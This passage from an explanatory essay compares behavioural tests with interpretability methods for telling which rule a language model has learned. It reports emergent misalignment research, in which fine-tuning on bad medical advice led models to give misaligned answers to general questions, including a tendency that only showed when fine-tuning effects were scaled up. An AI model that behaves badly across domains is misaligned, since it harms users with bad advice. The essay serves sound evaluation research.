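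In models with only one attention head per layer, however, the search on average found neither network, although the full models gave hierarchical answers about 70% of the time. Ahuja and colleagues leave open what rule those models use.

A similar question arises when developers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area can make a model behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention a survey in which experts found this highly unexpected. Examples of bad medical advice fit two readings, "give bad medical advice" and the broader "behave badly in general", and only questions outside medicine can distinguish them.

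Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. To get a version that was misaligned only in medicine, they added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour outside medicine. This version gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

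The researchers then compared what the two kinds of fine-tuning had added to the model, in three ways:

- They scaled the additions up and down and measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the training examples. The general solution achieved a lower loss with a smaller addition.
- They mixed noise into the additions with the formula x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where x is the original addition, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster.
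- They removed the penalty and continued training. The narrow solution turned into the general one.

The general model's lower loss is puzzling, because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine ought to fit medical examples just as well. In the discussion of these results, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions first, and that each one it misses adds a lot to its loss. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the training answer. If the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. If the narrow model gives 0.6 on 95% of the questions but only 0.001 on the 5% it fails to recognise, its loss is 0.83, although it does better on nearly every question. A commenter replied that language models are surely good at recognising medical questions. The researchers haven't yet tested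 the explanation.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other solutions by changing how the learning rate varied during fine-tuning. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. This is consistent with training favouring the general solution, but it doesn't prove that no alternative exists. The size of the effect may depend heavily on the data. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. The same paper reports only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

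Inspection did reveal a tendency towards general misalignment that the behavioural test had missed in some of Soligo and colleagues' models. Trained with a weaker penalty, these models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, just like the narrow ones, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the additions from fine-tuning. The models had learned the broad tendency too weakly for it to affect their answers, so a tester who had only those answers would have concluded that they had learned the narrow rule.

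### Whether inspection removes the bias

Looking inside a model avoids some problems of forced-choice tests. For example, a model's tendency to pick the name listed first may not affect a probe that reads colour from an earlier layer. But the researcher's choice of labels, layer and intervention can also favour one interpretation.

The clearest case is a probe's labels, which can fit more than one reading. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses probes that separate true statements from false ones. A true statement such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" is also widely believed. If all the examples are like this, they are shared items for the readings "true" and "widely believed", and the probe will succeed whichever of the two the model represents. Popular misconceptions would be diagnostic items, because they are widely believed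 but false. Friedman and Duede also note that one probe for truth, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, so it can't have found a general representation of truth.

They also argue that some distinctions require behavioural evidence in any case. A barrister may treat a client's story as true in court without believing it. Either attitude would guide what the barrister says there, and the difference appears only in other situations, such as deciding whether to lend the client money. In their view, a probe can't separate believing a claim from merely treating it as true unless researchers know how the model behaves across many situations. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, in which someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never discover that birds fly.

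This argument counts against relying on internal evidence alone. It doesn't show that behavioural evidence is enough, and Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results. Soligo and colleagues' scaled-up models are one example, though the researchers recognised the result as misalignment only because the models' answers changed.

Even if everyone agrees on the labels, one network may have several explanations. An explanation usually specifies an algorithm and the part of the network that carries it out. Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether standard criteria single out one algorithm and one part of the network, and found that more than one explanation could satisfy the criteria at every stage.

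Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a network lights a lamp when exactly one of two switches is on. One of its units is active if at least one switch is on, another is active only if both are on, and the lamp lights when the first unit is active and the second isn't. A researcher could describe the rule as "at least one, but not both" or as "neither both off nor both on". Both descriptions fit the same activations and predict the same lamp state for every setting of the switches.

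Ambiguity about which part of the network implements the rule is more serious. If a network has spare copies of a mechanism, different sets of components may each reproduce its answers on the inputs tested but differ on new ones. In Li and colleagues' bracket models, evening out the attention had effects on ordinary strings that correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on diagnostic strings. A researcher who had tested the intervention only on ordinary strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

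Supporters of internal methods reply that behavioural scores have failed badly enough to justify examining mechanisms directly. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) make this case in *Beyond Accuracy* for tasks with a known correct procedure. They trained two small language models to turn English requests into database queries. A request might ask for a "url" when the database calls that column "website", so a model should look up the name in the schema, which describes the database. One model had the schema in both training and testing, and it got 99.1% of names right. The other model never had the schema but still got 93.5% right by exploiting patterns in the data.

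Their alternative uses 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the schema. A model passes on a pair if it meets three conditions:

1. Changing the word shifts the model's preference between the right and wrong answers by more than a set amount.
2. Inserting the original word's activations into the run with the changed word restores at least 90% of that preference at some layer.
3. The layer that most often works across the pairs also works for this one.

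For example, if the preference score falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the insertion raises it to 1.9, the insertion has restored 1.4 of the lost 1.5, or 93%. The model trained with the schema passed on 76 pairs and the other passed on 59. Habibi and colleagues point out that this gap of 17 percentage points is larger than the gap of about 5 points in the accuracy of names.

The comparison is less favourable if a query counts as correct only when the whole of it is right. The models then scored 94.0% and 72.1%, each tested in the format it had trained on. The first condition is also a behavioural test, because it changes the input and measures the effect on the output. The other two add evidence about where the effect arises.

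The 59 passes are the more serious problem. A model trained without a schema can't have learned from that training to look names up in one, yet it met all three conditions more than half the time. Its preferences may shift whenever a word in the prompt changes, for reasons unrelated to looking up names. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need calibration on tasks where researchers already know the mechanism. Internal methods therefore need reference learners as much as forced-choice tests do, including some that lack the mechanism and should fail.
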